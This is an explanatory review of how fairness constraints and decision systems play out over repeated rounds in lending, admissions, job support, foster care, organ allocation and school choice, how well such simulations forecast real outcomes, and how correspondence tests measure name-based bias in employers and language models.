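With α = 0.5 and β = 5, each group loses half its average score every round and gains 5 times its selection rate. If the averages start at 1.6 for the protected group and 1.7 for everyone else, the gap grows by about 40% in each of the first few rounds. Eventually the protected group's average falls to 0, and the others get all 50 places with an average of 2.5.

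The program makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equalized odds throughout. Demographic parity instead gives places to one sixth of each group, or about 17 and 33 people. Both groups' averages move to 1.67. Once they are equal, choosing the best people in each group is the same as choosing the best people overall, so the constraint lowers accuracy somewhat at first but not in the long run.

Demographic parity lowers the other group's average from 2.5 to 1.67, and the total across all 300 people is 500 either way. In this model, it redistributes a fixed amount of advantage, whereas Hu and Chen's constraint can increase the amount. Paaßen and colleagues say their model is not necessarily realistic and shows only that such situations can exist. It also assumes that selecting more people from a group always raises the group's average. In Liu and colleagues' lending example, selecting more people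 stops raising the average once the lender reaches people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

### Whether selection helps or discourages people

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, used a model that can produce either result. It has four probabilities for each group: the chance that a qualified person stays qualified after being accepted or after being rejected, and the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified after each decision. Together with the employer's or lender's policy, these determine the share of the group that is qualified in the next round:

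next base rate = qualified people who stay qualified + unqualified people who become qualified.

Acceptance can give someone a "leg-up", for example through training or money. It can also reduce their motivation to improve. Suppose that after acceptance, 90% of qualified people stay qualified and 50% of unqualified people become qualified, but that after rejection the figures are 70% and 20%. Acceptance clearly helps. Now swap the two pairs of figures, so that acceptance discourages people. The table gives the group's long-run base rate under a strict and a more generous policy:

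| | Accepts 60% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people | Accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance helps | 56% | 65% |
| Acceptance discourages | 68% | 63% |

The same increase in generosity raises the base rate by nine points in the first case and lowers it by five in the second. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for fairness constraints. They assumed that scores mean the same thing in both groups, but that one group has a harder time becoming or staying qualified. Under those assumptions, demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the long-run gap when acceptance helps and widen it when acceptance discourages.

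The effects differ when the gap has another cause. Suppose acceptance helps both groups equally, but unqualified people in B tend to score lower than unqualified people in A. If the employer gains enough from accepting a qualified person relative to what it loses by accepting an unqualified one, equal opportunity always narrows the gap, while demographic parity may narrow it or leave A disadvantaged instead. If two groups would have become equal without a fairness constraint, imposing one creates a gap whenever their scores are distributed differently.

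The researchers also simulated lending with the 2003 credit scores. When acceptance helped and both racial groups responded to it in the same way, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity widened the gap in some settings, such as when creditworthy people who were refused a loan rarely stayed creditworthy. These results look like the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found with the same scores because the two studies make different assumptions about how a loan affects someone who is unlikely to repay. Liu and colleagues assume that it usually ends in a damaging default, while these simulations assume that it improves the person's chances of repaying next time. The credit data can't be used to test which assumption is right, because they don't record what would have happened to the same person without the loan.

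Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and leadership improved repayment. Such training changes the probabilities themselves, and increasing any of the four raises a group's long-run base rate, whichever effect dominates. Changing thresholds can move a base rate only within a range. In the example where acceptance helps, the group's base rate would be 40% if everyone were rejected and 83% if everyone were accepted. If another group could reach only 35% even with everyone accepted, no pair of thresholds could make the two groups' base rates equal.

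Some feedback loops never settle into a stable state. One simulation based on the COMPAS data modeled decisions about whether to imprison people. Among 125 settings in which prison made people less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate kept rising and falling in 29%. A high rate led to more imprisonment, which lowered the rate. The lower rate then led to less imprisonment, and the rate rose again.

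Researchers have since tried to put long-term goals into the program's instructions. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) defines long-term fairness as an equal average gain in qualification for each group. If group A's base rate rises from 50% to 60% and group B's from 30% to 40%, the policy meets this definition, although the 20-point gap remains. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) instead requires the fairness gap to stay within a small tolerance at every step, and also addresses the problem that an organisation sees outcomes only for the people it selects.

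### Gaps that appear by chance

These models of lending and hiring all start with some difference between the groups. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* whether repeated selection on merit could create a lasting gap between identical groups. They describe the selection as college admission over many generations. People are either "high type" or "low type", and the college has places for fewer than half of them. It measures merit perfectly, admits high types first, and treats equally qualified people in both groups alike. Anyone who attends becomes or stays a high type with probability p. High types who are not admitted are much less likely to remain high types, and low types who are not admitted remain low types.

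On average, the groups end up equal. If the college has places for 30% of people and p is 0.9, the share of high types in each group settles at 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. In small populations, however, the groups repeatedly drift apart by chance before they come back together. With ten people in each group and places for 10%, all the high types may at some point belong to one group. Even with 100 people in each group, the largest gap over 100 generations averages about half the maximum possible. Chance can therefore matter for promotions in a small department or for a fellowship with few places, though it matters little in a large university system.

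A gap can last a long time even though nothing sustains it. On average, it shrinks each generation to at most p times its previous size, so with p = 0.9 it may take up to seven generations to halve. The gap shrinks more slowly when the college is more valuable, because the children of those who attended are more likely to be admitted themselves.

The result changes if the group with more high types gets a small extra advantage, for instance because its members help each other find work. Pokharel and colleagues model this by giving everyone in the leading group who misses out on college a slightly better chance of being a high type. If that advantage is three percentage points, college has places for 30% of people, and high types in the other group never stay high types without college, their equations lead to about 35% high types in the leading group and 20% in the other, a permanent gap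 of 15 points. If the advantage is 15 points or more, the other group gets no college places.

Luck determines which group leads, just as separated neighbourhoods formed in Schelling's model although none of the simulated residents wanted that much separation. A second simulation, with continuous ability scores, produced the same pattern. The researchers conclude that reaching equality once is not enough, because random gaps will keep appearing. This is convincing for small populations. In large ones, a gap would more likely begin with a historical advantage than with luck, but the same network effect could sustain it.

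### When a fairer policy is also cheaper

A lender usually decides how much fairness it can afford by testing policies on past data, where more fairness means less profit. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when that trade-off disappears once the policy has changed the borrowers. They consider policies that minimise

(1 − λ) × the lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

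where λ is the weight on fairness. Each policy is the best available on the original data for its value of λ. They then measure its loss and unfairness again on the population that it produces, and ask whether a policy with a higher λ now does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

Whether it does depends partly on the definition of unfairness. One definition, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the burden on the worse-off group. A lender can reduce this burden by accepting more people from that group without rejecting anyone else. Under this definition, some increase in λ is better for both sides if accepting disadvantaged people at the lender's break-even point leaves them in a condition that costs the lender less than the condition rejection would leave them in.

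A lending policy that looks slightly too generous on the old data can earn more once loans have changed borrowers' scores, as the earlier figures show. A lender with an 80% break-even point expects to make nothing on a borrower with exactly that chance of repaying. But the loan raises the borrower's score by an average of 0.8 × 75 − 0.2 × 150 = 30 points. The four in five who repay come back as profitable customers, and the lender can refuse most of those who defaulted. If it had rejected them all the first time, it would still expect to make nothing on them.

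The second version of unfairness is the difference between the two groups' burdens. A lender can reduce that difference by accepting fewer people from the advantaged group, but it may lose good customers by doing so. A higher λ then benefits both sides only if the lender gains more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one.

On the credit-score data, policies with a small weight on fairness did worse than fairer ones when the lender counted profits and losses only on the people it accepted. The smallest weight that brought an improvement was larger when repayment raised scores by more, relative to how much default lowered them. The analysis assumes that one score summarises each person and that the lender keeps the same policy after the population changes. It compares only policies that were optimal on the original data. Its rules for how scores change are adapted from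 Liu and colleagues, so the same uncertainty about a loan's actual effects applies here.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against using accuracy to judge whether a policy has worked. Suppose 100 people each have a 50% chance of repaying. A lender will be wrong about 50 of them on average, whether it accepts or rejects them all. If bad loans then reduce everyone's chance to 10%, the lender can reject them all and be wrong about only ten on average. Its accuracy has risen from 50% to 90% because its loans made the borrowers worse off.

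## Testing policies in simulation before use, and checking the forecasts, 2018 to 2026

Most models of feedback loops show what could happen to two invented groups, but employers, lenders and agencies need to know what will happen if they adopt a particular policy. They can't wait ten years to see whether a scoring tool widens a gap, and they would struggle to defend deliberately trying out a policy that may harm a group. A simulation lets them try the policy on invented people first, but it helps only if its forecast is roughly right. Few fairness researchers have been able to check their forecasts, so the best evidence of accuracy comes from work on organ transplants and school places.

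### How a fairness simulation is run

She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, describe a procedure that works for many kinds of decision. For a lender, it goes as follows:

1. Build a population in which each person has a group and other relevant traits, such as a credit score. The traits can come from real records or from an assumed distribution.
2. Choose a decision rule, such as a minimum score or a trained model with a fairness constraint.
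3. Choose a response rule that determines how each decision changes people. She and colleagues draw the change in a credit score from one bell curve after an approval and from another after a refusal.
4. Apply the decision rule, change the population according to the response rule, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. Measure the gap between groups in every round.
6. Run the whole simulation again with new random draws until the average result settles.
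7. Change the uncertain assumptions and start again.

A series of gaps has to be reduced to one number before anyone can compare policies. She and colleagues use two:

average increase = average gap over all rounds − gap in the first round

maximum increase = largest gap in any round − gap in the first round.

If the gap is 2, 6, 10 and 6 points in successive rounds, the average increase is 4 and the maximum increase is 8. A lender whose gap is 20 points in every round scores 0 on both. A good score can therefore mean that a system started out unfair and stayed that way.

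For the sixth step, they stop after m runs if

1.96 × standard deviation of the results ÷ (average result × √m) < 0.05,

which means that the average is probably within 5% of its true value. If the average increase is 4 points and the runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, this takes 97 runs. If the standard deviation is half a point, it takes 25.

The last step can become very large, since ten assumptions with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations. But 12 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of values from any two assumptions, which can reveal combined effects that changing one assumption at a time would miss. A regression then estimates how much of the variation in the results comes from each assumption, though any assumption the researcher never varies will appear to have no effect.

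### Lending over many rounds

In February 2020 Google released ML-fairness-gym, free software for building such simulations (Srinivasan, 2020). Its main example extends Liu and colleagues' lending problem from one round to many. In that problem, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it.

In Liu and colleagues' one-round analysis of real credit scores, equal opportunity raised the disadvantaged group's average score by about as much as unconstrained lending did. The Google team, led by Alexander D'Amour, got a different result over many rounds. According to the summary by Palit, Das and colleagues in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a lender that satisfied equal opportunity at each step harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a profit-maximising lender did not. To equalise true positive rates, a lender may have to accept lower scores from the disadvantaged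 group, which brings in more people who will default. Each default lowers the borrower's score and makes their next loan riskier. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) also warns that policies can widen the credit gap even if they satisfy a fairness measure at every step. A lower threshold does give the group more loans, so whether the group is worse off depends partly on whether one counts loans or credit scores.

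Srinivasan also reports that equal true positive rates in each round don't guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose a lender approves 50% of reliable applicants from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. Group A has 100 reliable applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over both years the lender approves 320 of 400 in A (80%) and 240 of 400 in B (60%), a gap that an auditor checking each year separately would miss.

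The choice of response rule can determine whether a loan is expected to help the borrower. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses scores from 1 to 10, and a borrower gains one point by repaying and loses one by defaulting. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying can therefore expect to gain 0.2 points. In Liu and colleagues' main example, a default lowers the score twice as much as a repayment raises it, so the same person can expect to lose 15 points on a much longer scale.

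### Finding the assumptions that matter

She and colleagues tested their procedure on three systems, using data or models from earlier research. In the lending case they simulated 768 combinations of settings, and the gap in selection rates between Black and white applicants grew by 3.2 points on average. Whether the lender maximised profit or satisfied equal opportunity explained 77% of the variation in how far the gap grew, and it grew less when the lender maximised profit. This agrees with the Google result, but it is weak evidence for maximising profit, because the measure subtracts each lender's starting gap and compares selection rates, which equal opportunity does not try to equalise.

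The second case was based on NarxCare, software that American doctors and pharmacists use to judge a patient's risk of opioid addiction. A high score can lead a doctor to prescribe too little pain relief, which sends the patient to more doctors and raises the score further. Across 168 combinations of settings, the gap between the average risk scores of men and women grew from 0.25% to 2.86%. The choice between two types of machine learning model accounted for 97% of the variation. The score at which doctors should act made little difference in this case.

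The third case was predictive policing, where the disparity between districts grew from 0.7% to 21.5% on average. The amount of crime the police discovered outside the predicted hotspots explained 69% of the variation, and discovering more of it reduced the disparity. She and her colleagues suggest sending some officers to other areas. The simulation showed that discovery outside the hotspots is important to measure, but it did not compare alternative policies, because all 105 combinations used the same prediction model and the same 50 hotspots and differed only in assumptions about how the police discover crime.

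### When people leave the data

The Austrian Public Employment Service, AMS, developed a system that sorts jobseekers by whether their chances of finding work soon are low, moderate or high, and gives most support to the middle group. Its use of gender as an input caused a public controversy. In *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) built an agent-based model inspired by this system, though they say it is not a study of AMS itself. Their model has only two categories, low and high, so they can't use it to test the policy of giving most support to a middle group.

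Each simulated jobseeker has two skills, and the average of the two determines the chance of getting a job. The groups are alike in the first skill, but one group is weaker on average in the second. Employers see both skills, but the agency sees only the first. It uses that skill to predict who will find work, and in half of the simulations it also uses group membership. It gives people with high predicted prospects one round of help and sends them straight back to the job market. People with low predicted prospects get six rounds' worth of help but can't take a job for five rounds. In the basic scenario, one round of help closes 0.2% of the distance between a person's skill and the maximum, so six rounds close about 1.2%.

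The researchers simulated four ways of distributing help, each with biased and unbiased employers and with both prediction models, and ran each combination ten times. When the agency used group membership, the skill gap between the groups shrank in every scenario, though never to zero. It shrank least when only people with high prospects got help. When the agency did not use group membership, help had almost no effect on the gap, with one exception.

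Using group membership narrowed the gap because it put more disadvantaged people in the low category, where they usually got more help. But it also mislabelled some people. With unbiased employers, roughly 10% to 20% of those in the low category had high prospects and would have been classified correctly if they had belonged to the other group. The share was about twice as high with biased employers. In this model, mislabelled people usually get extra training but take longer to find work. Scher and colleagues still regard the mislabelling as discrimination and suggest adding checks to catch it.

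The exception arose when employers were biased and the agency helped only people with high prospects. The gap then narrowed even when group membership was not used, although most of the help went to the advantaged group. That group's most skilled members found jobs quickly, which lowered the average skill of those still looking. The researchers measured the gap only among people looking for work, so it shrank without the disadvantaged group becoming more skilled.

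People can also leave because they have given up. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, a gap of 20 points. If 10 rejected applicants from A and 30 from B stop applying, and the bank approves the same people as before, it now approves 60 of 90 from A and 40 of 70 from B. The gap falls to about 10 points, although nobody has been treated any better.

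Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, a workshop paper by researchers in Amsterdam, Bristol and Southampton, simulated this process. Each applicant watches ten others, eight of them from the same group. Rejected applicants stop applying if they could have repaid and the bank also rejected them in the previous round, or if they see it rejecting their own group more often than the other. After five rounds, the results were:

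| Lender's constraint | Applicants remaining | Gap between groups in share remaining, round 2 | Long-term unfairness (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 26.6 points | 0.24 |
| Equal opportunity | 22% | 4.2 points | 0.33 |
| Demographic parity | 18% | 9.4 points | 0.61 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 24% | 0.8 points | 0.05 |

The unconstrained lender looked fairer than the lenders that followed the two standard criteria, partly because disadvantaged applicants gave up. Its unfairness was higher in a comparison where nobody could leave. Under demographic parity, the other group left faster.

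Long-term counterfactual fairness requires that a person's chance of approval in a later round not depend on their group. Its success is less impressive than it looks because the constraint and the measure of unfairness come from the same earlier paper. The simulation also removes anyone the bank rejects who would have defaulted. The shares remaining therefore reflect the loss of both discouraged borrowers and people the bank was right to refuse, and a real lender should count the two separately.

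### Foster care in New York

Du, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) made much more use of real records in *A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System*. They simulated what would happen if New York adopted a tool like one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. They looked at how many children would be in foster care, as well as racial disparities, because a 2018 federal law encourages states to keep children with their families.

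The researchers began with records of children in care from 2000 to 2017 and found two kinds of stay, short and long. Among white children who entered care at age ten, the median short stay was 10 days and the median long stay was 680 days. For Black children the medians were 9 and 804 days. The researchers estimated how many children entered care each month and how long they stayed, then simulated 2018 without using any data from that year.

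The simulated and actual monthly numbers had a correlation of 0.98 for both Black and white children. For the proportion of children in care who were Black, which matters more for fairness, the correlation was 0.78. Correlation shows whether two series rise and fall together, so a forecast that was 20% too high every month would still have a correlation of 1. The check also covers only the part of the system that has records. The data include nobody who was reported but never entered care, so the researchers had to assume how screening works.

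In the simulation, staff were assumed to investigate 70% of reports about children who would have long stays and 10% of those about children who would have short ones. Caseworkers then confirmed the same percentages of the investigated cases in each group. The simulated tool completely replaced staff in deciding which reports to investigate, which the designers of the Pennsylvania tool never intended. It learned from whether earlier reports had ended with a child in care.

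The tool increased the number of children in care under every assumption the researchers tried about how easily it could tell the two kinds of case apart, and the increase was largest when this was easy. Under the assumed percentages, when humans make both decisions, they investigate 70 of every 100 reported children with long-term cases and confirm 70% of those, so 49 children enter care. A tool that recognises these cases would have all 100 investigated. If caseworkers still confirm 70%, 70 children enter care. A more accurate tool works against the aim of the new law because it has learned from what the old system did.

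This result depends on how the researchers trained the tool. They discarded enough reports of children who hadn't entered care to make the two outcomes equally common in the training data. Without that step, a well-calibrated tool would give long-term cases a 49% chance of entering care, and the usual 50% threshold would screen most of them out. Du and colleagues didn't vary the threshold because they considered it a separate value judgement. A state that wanted fewer children in care could raise the threshold.

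They also tested what happens if people report Black families too readily. The simulation kept the number of Black children entering care for short stays the same, but reduced the share of reports about them that staff investigate from 10% to 6%. At the lower rate, it would take 1,000 reports to produce 60 investigations, up from 600 reports. The tool made more mistakes about Black children because it had more unnecessary reports to judge, and both the number of children in care and the racial disparity rose. The child welfare agency can't easily prevent this, since the bias comes from the people who make the reports.

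### Eutopia, a test bed where applicants respond

Palit and colleagues published a lending simulator called Eutopia in July 2026. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on American income data. The men start richer. People apply for loans more often if their group is wealthier or has recently had more approvals, so a lender's decisions affect who applies next.

The lender is a program that uses reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out decisions and moves toward those that earn a higher reward. One version allows for the way its policy changes who applies, while another ignores this. When both tried only to maximise profit, the first earned 7.5 million and the second 1.1 million, because the second ended up approving nearly everyone. The version that anticipates applicants' responses gave these results with different aims:

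| Lender's aim | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth ÷ women's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, minus a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit, minus a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Profit, plus a bonus for the poorer group's average wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

Penalising unequal true positive rates achieved little. The penalty automatically grows while the rates differ and fades once they are equal. The lender soon equalised them and was then free to maximise profit. But men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. True positive rates count only people who apply, so they didn't show that fewer and fewer women were applying. The share of women who received a loan in each period fell to 1.8% under this policy, while the share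 of men kept rising.

Penalising unequal wealth nearly closed the gap but cost the lender about a third of its profit. Almost everyone received a loan at some point, whereas policies based on true positive rates left out 15% to 26% of each group. The bonus for the poorer group overcorrected, and women's wealth grew ten times as much as men's.

Palit and colleagues recommend the penalty for unequal wealth, but Eutopia makes generous lending look safer than it is. Its borrowers gain wealth if they repay and lose nothing if they default. D'Amour's team found that defaults lowered scores and made later loans riskier, but that harm can't occur in Eutopia because each person's risk of default stays fixed. The warning about people who stop applying is more convincing, because a real lender that looks only at its applicants would miss them too.

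### The liver model and the Share 35 rule

None of these studies compared a policy's predicted effect with what happened after it was adopted, but transplant researchers have. The United States has too few donated livers for the patients who need them, and the Liver Simulated Allocation Model is a program for testing new rules about who gets one. It uses data on real donors and patients, offers each liver to patients in the order the rule sets, and estimates from past behaviour whether each offer will be accepted.

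On 18 June 2013 a rule called Share 35 gave very sick patients access to livers from anywhere in their region. It applied to patients with a score of at least 35 on the MELD scale, which measures the severity of liver disease. Pyke, Schladt and colleagues (2015), in *Historical Comparison of Projected and Observed Liver Transplants*, simulated a year under the old rule and a year under the new one, then compared them with the actual years before and after the change. They ran the simulations after the rule took effect, but used patients and donors from 2010. Lake, Pyke and Schladt, in *Introduction to the Liver Simulated Allocation Model*, give fuller results:

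| Outcome | Simulated, old rule | Simulated, new rule | Actual, year before | Actual, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 6,074 | 6,102 | 6,028 | 6,361 |
| Livers not used | 9.3% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| Transplants using a liver from elsewhere in the region | 28.6% | 33.5% | 20.4% | 31.8% |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years, MELD 35 or more | 862 | 1,258 | 1,085 | 1,478 |
| Deaths per 100 patient-years on the waiting list, MELD 35 or more | 105 | 100 | 157 | 143 |
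| Black patients' share of transplants | 11.9% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 10.8% |

The model predicted the direction of change correctly in every row, but its levels were often wrong, and so were the sizes of some changes. Regional sharing rose by 11.4 percentage points, more than twice the 4.9 points in the simulation. Before the rule changed, deaths among the sickest patients on the MELD scale were about 50% higher than simulated, and afterwards they were about 40% higher.

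The simulation's estimate of how the rule itself would change total transplants was close. It forecast a rise of 28, while the actual rise was 333. But the simulation used the same donors for both rules, and in reality the number of livers recovered for transplant rose by 320. If that number had stayed the same and the share of livers used had improved as it did, there would have been about 43 more transplants.

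Other forecasts got the direction of change wrong. For the most urgent patients, who fall outside the MELD scale, simulated deaths per 100 patient-years rose from 458 to 502, while actual deaths fell from 542 to 396. Repeated runs had already shown that this forecast was unreliable, with results ranging from 359 to 529 under the old rule and from 379 to 653 under the new one. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Liver Simulated Allocation Modeling*, reached a similar overall conclusion about Share 35. The model predicted the direction of change correctly, but it predicted too few transplants and too many deaths on the waiting list.

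### School choice in Boston

Boston parents rank the public schools they want their child to attend, and a computer assigns places using these rankings, priorities such as having a sibling at the school, and a lottery. In 2013 the city wanted to send children to schools closer to home without reducing access to good schools, and asked two economists to forecast the effects of several plans. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (Pathak and Shi, 2018) later compared the forecasts with what families did. Under the plan Boston chose, a typical applicant for the first of the two main entry grades kept nine school choices, lost sixteen and gained three.

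The economists used earlier rankings to estimate how much families value features such as a short distance from home. In the simplest version of their model, the chance that a family ranks school j first is

e^(value of school j) ÷ the sum of e^(value) over all the schools available.

A family choosing between two schools with values of 1 and 0 ranks the first higher 73% of the time. The economists simulated families' rankings of the schools on the new lists, ran the city's assignment procedure on those rankings, and predicted how far children would travel, how many would have no place, and which neighbourhoods would have access to better schools. They published the forecasts before families made their choices, so they couldn't try several models and report only the one that fitted.

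The economists also made forecasts with a simple rule of thumb, in which families prefer schools with better test results and choose the closest among schools of similar quality. In one of the two grades, this did as well as the statistical models. The main problem was that the economists had mispredicted who would apply. When they used the actual applicants instead, the models beat the rule of thumb in both grades. Re-estimating the models with the new rankings didn't significantly improve them, which suggests that families' preferences had stayed much the same.

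In the transplant figures too, the estimate of the policy's effect was good but the forecast of the number of people or organs involved was poor. Boston was also unusually easy to forecast because the economists had families' full rankings and exact addresses, and the assignment system gave parents no reason to misstate their preferences. Earlier forecasts of travel on BART, San Francisco's rapid transit system, had also gone well, but Daniel McFadden, the economist who led that work, said "We were lucky to be so accurate" (quoted in Pathak and Shi, 2017).

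### A fairness correction that failed in Amsterdam

Amsterdam had less success with Smart Check, a system for picking out welfare applications for closer investigation, which the city tested on past data instead of a simulated population. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, these tests showed that the system wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality too often. The city changed the weight of different cases in the training data, which largely removed this bias. But when it tried the system on new applications in 2023, Dutch nationals and women were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city abandoned the project. The bias may have reversed because the past data covered people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, who may differ from ordinary applicants.

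### What goes wrong, and what remains reliable

People change their behaviour when the rules change. The liver model assumed, based on past records, that doctors are less likely to accept a liver from far away. But under the old rule, most livers that travelled far had already been turned down by every local hospital, so doctors had good reason to be wary of them. Once a new rule offers good livers across a whole region, doctors should accept more livers from far away. Lake and colleagues therefore expected the model to underestimate the number of transplants under wider sharing.

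Simulations also leave out institutions that could strengthen or cancel an effect. *Systemic Fairness* (2023) points out that most research considers a single bank, college or employer. A borrower whom one bank rejects may get a loan from another, so the gap at one bank may be larger or smaller than the gap across the market. Scher and colleagues assume there are enough jobs for everyone with sufficient skills. If jobs are scarce, training one person may only move them ahead of someone else. In the New York simulation, caseworkers confirm the same share of cases even when the tool sends them many more, which busy staff might not do.

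Sometimes the data needed to check a model do not exist. A lender doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and the New York records don't show which children would have been safe at home. Running a simulation more times reduces random error but doesn't supply the missing data.

Modellers disagree about how far to adjust for such problems. Blandon, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing LSAM's ability to account for changes in organ donation*, changed the liver model to include more donors and different decisions about accepting organs, and concluded that it can account for such changes. Wood, Weaver and colleagues (2024), in *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system*, objected that Blandon's team had added donors without reflecting the rise in real donors' ages and had not updated the waiting list. Wood's team recommend checking each part of a model,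 and the whole, against recent data before changing any rule. They regard simulation results as estimates of what would have happened in a past period under another rule, not as predictions.

A comparison between two policies can be right even if both forecasts are wrong, as long as they are wrong by about the same amount in the same direction. For patients with a MELD score of at least 35, the liver model underestimated the transplant rate by 223 under the old rule and by 220 under the new one. These errors almost cancelled, so the model predicted an increase of 396 when the actual increase was 393. An agency could have relied on the model to choose between the two rules, but not to decide how many surgeons to hire.

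Errors don't cancel if the uncertain assumption affects one policy more than the other. If defaults damage borrowers, a lender that accepts riskier people does more harm than the model predicts, while the prediction for a cautious lender hardly changes. That may be why the simulations disagree about maximising profit. In the Google study, maximising profit was better for the disadvantaged group than equal opportunity. In Eutopia, where defaults don't harm borrowers, it left a slightly larger gap than equal opportunity did. A lender choosing between the two policies should first find out what happens to its own borrowers after they default.

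## Testing language models with fictitious job applicants, 2004 to 2026

A correspondence test sends fictitious job applications to real employers. Social scientists have run such tests for about fifty years, and in the 2020s they began sending similar applications to language models. Findings differ on which groups the models favour, sometimes even for the same model.

### Fictitious applicants and real employers

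In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They altered real résumés from job-search websites, sorted them by quality, and usually sent each employer two higher-quality and two lower-quality résumés. Within each quality level, they randomly assigned the résumés distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, or distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They then counted callbacks, meaning invitations to interview.

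Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. These are callback rates of roughly 9.7% and 6.5%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67. A White name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. A better résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for White names but by less for Black names, so the gap was wider among stronger applicants. Employers who advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated Black applicants no more favourably than other employers did.

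Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. With so many applications, they could also compare companies. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between companies, so a company one standard deviation above the average had a gap of about 4 points. There was no significant average gap between men and women, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, some firms favoured women and others favoured men, which can leave the average near zero despite discrimination in both directions.

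### What a changed name isolates

Since researchers assign the names at random, differences in ability can't explain a gap in callbacks. But a name may suggest more than race. To check whether employers were reacting to social class, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up the education levels of mothers whose babies had each first name. They found little relationship between the mothers' education and callbacks.

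The test also provides little evidence about real applicants, whose résumés differ in more than their names. A program that deletes every name and pronoun before it scores a résumé will pass the test even if it relies on proxies for race. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues use a similar example and consider the test a conservative measure of disparate impact.

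Language models make one part of the test easier. A researcher can give a model the same application under two names and see both decisions, whereas an employer would notice the duplicate. If b pairs end with only the White-named applicant accepted and c pairs with only the Black-named one, then

gap = (b − c) ÷ number of pairs.

The gap is a net figure. If, in 1,000 pairs, the model favors the White name 30 times and the Black name never, the gap is 3 percentage points. The gap is the same if it favors the White name 130 times and the Black name 100 times, but then the decision depends on the name in 23% of pairs.

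### Findings that point in different directions

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested retrieval models, which convert résumés and job advertisements into lists of numbers and rank each résumé by how close its numbers are to the advertisement's. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that White-associated names had an advantage in 85% of comparisons and that Black men did worst. The 85% measures how often White-associated names had an advantage, not how large it was.

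An and colleagues (2025) gave more than 360,000 randomised résumés to models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. A test that compared Black and White names without separating men from women could have missed both effects. Karvonen and Marks (2025) describe the biases as mild, at 1% to 2%, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

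Gaebler and his co-authors used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported that a later version of the study covered 11 models and found differences that were often just a few percentage points.

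The largest comparison of models is by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. Each of 14 models answered "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone screening. These five show the range:

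| Model | Release date | Acceptance rate for White names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

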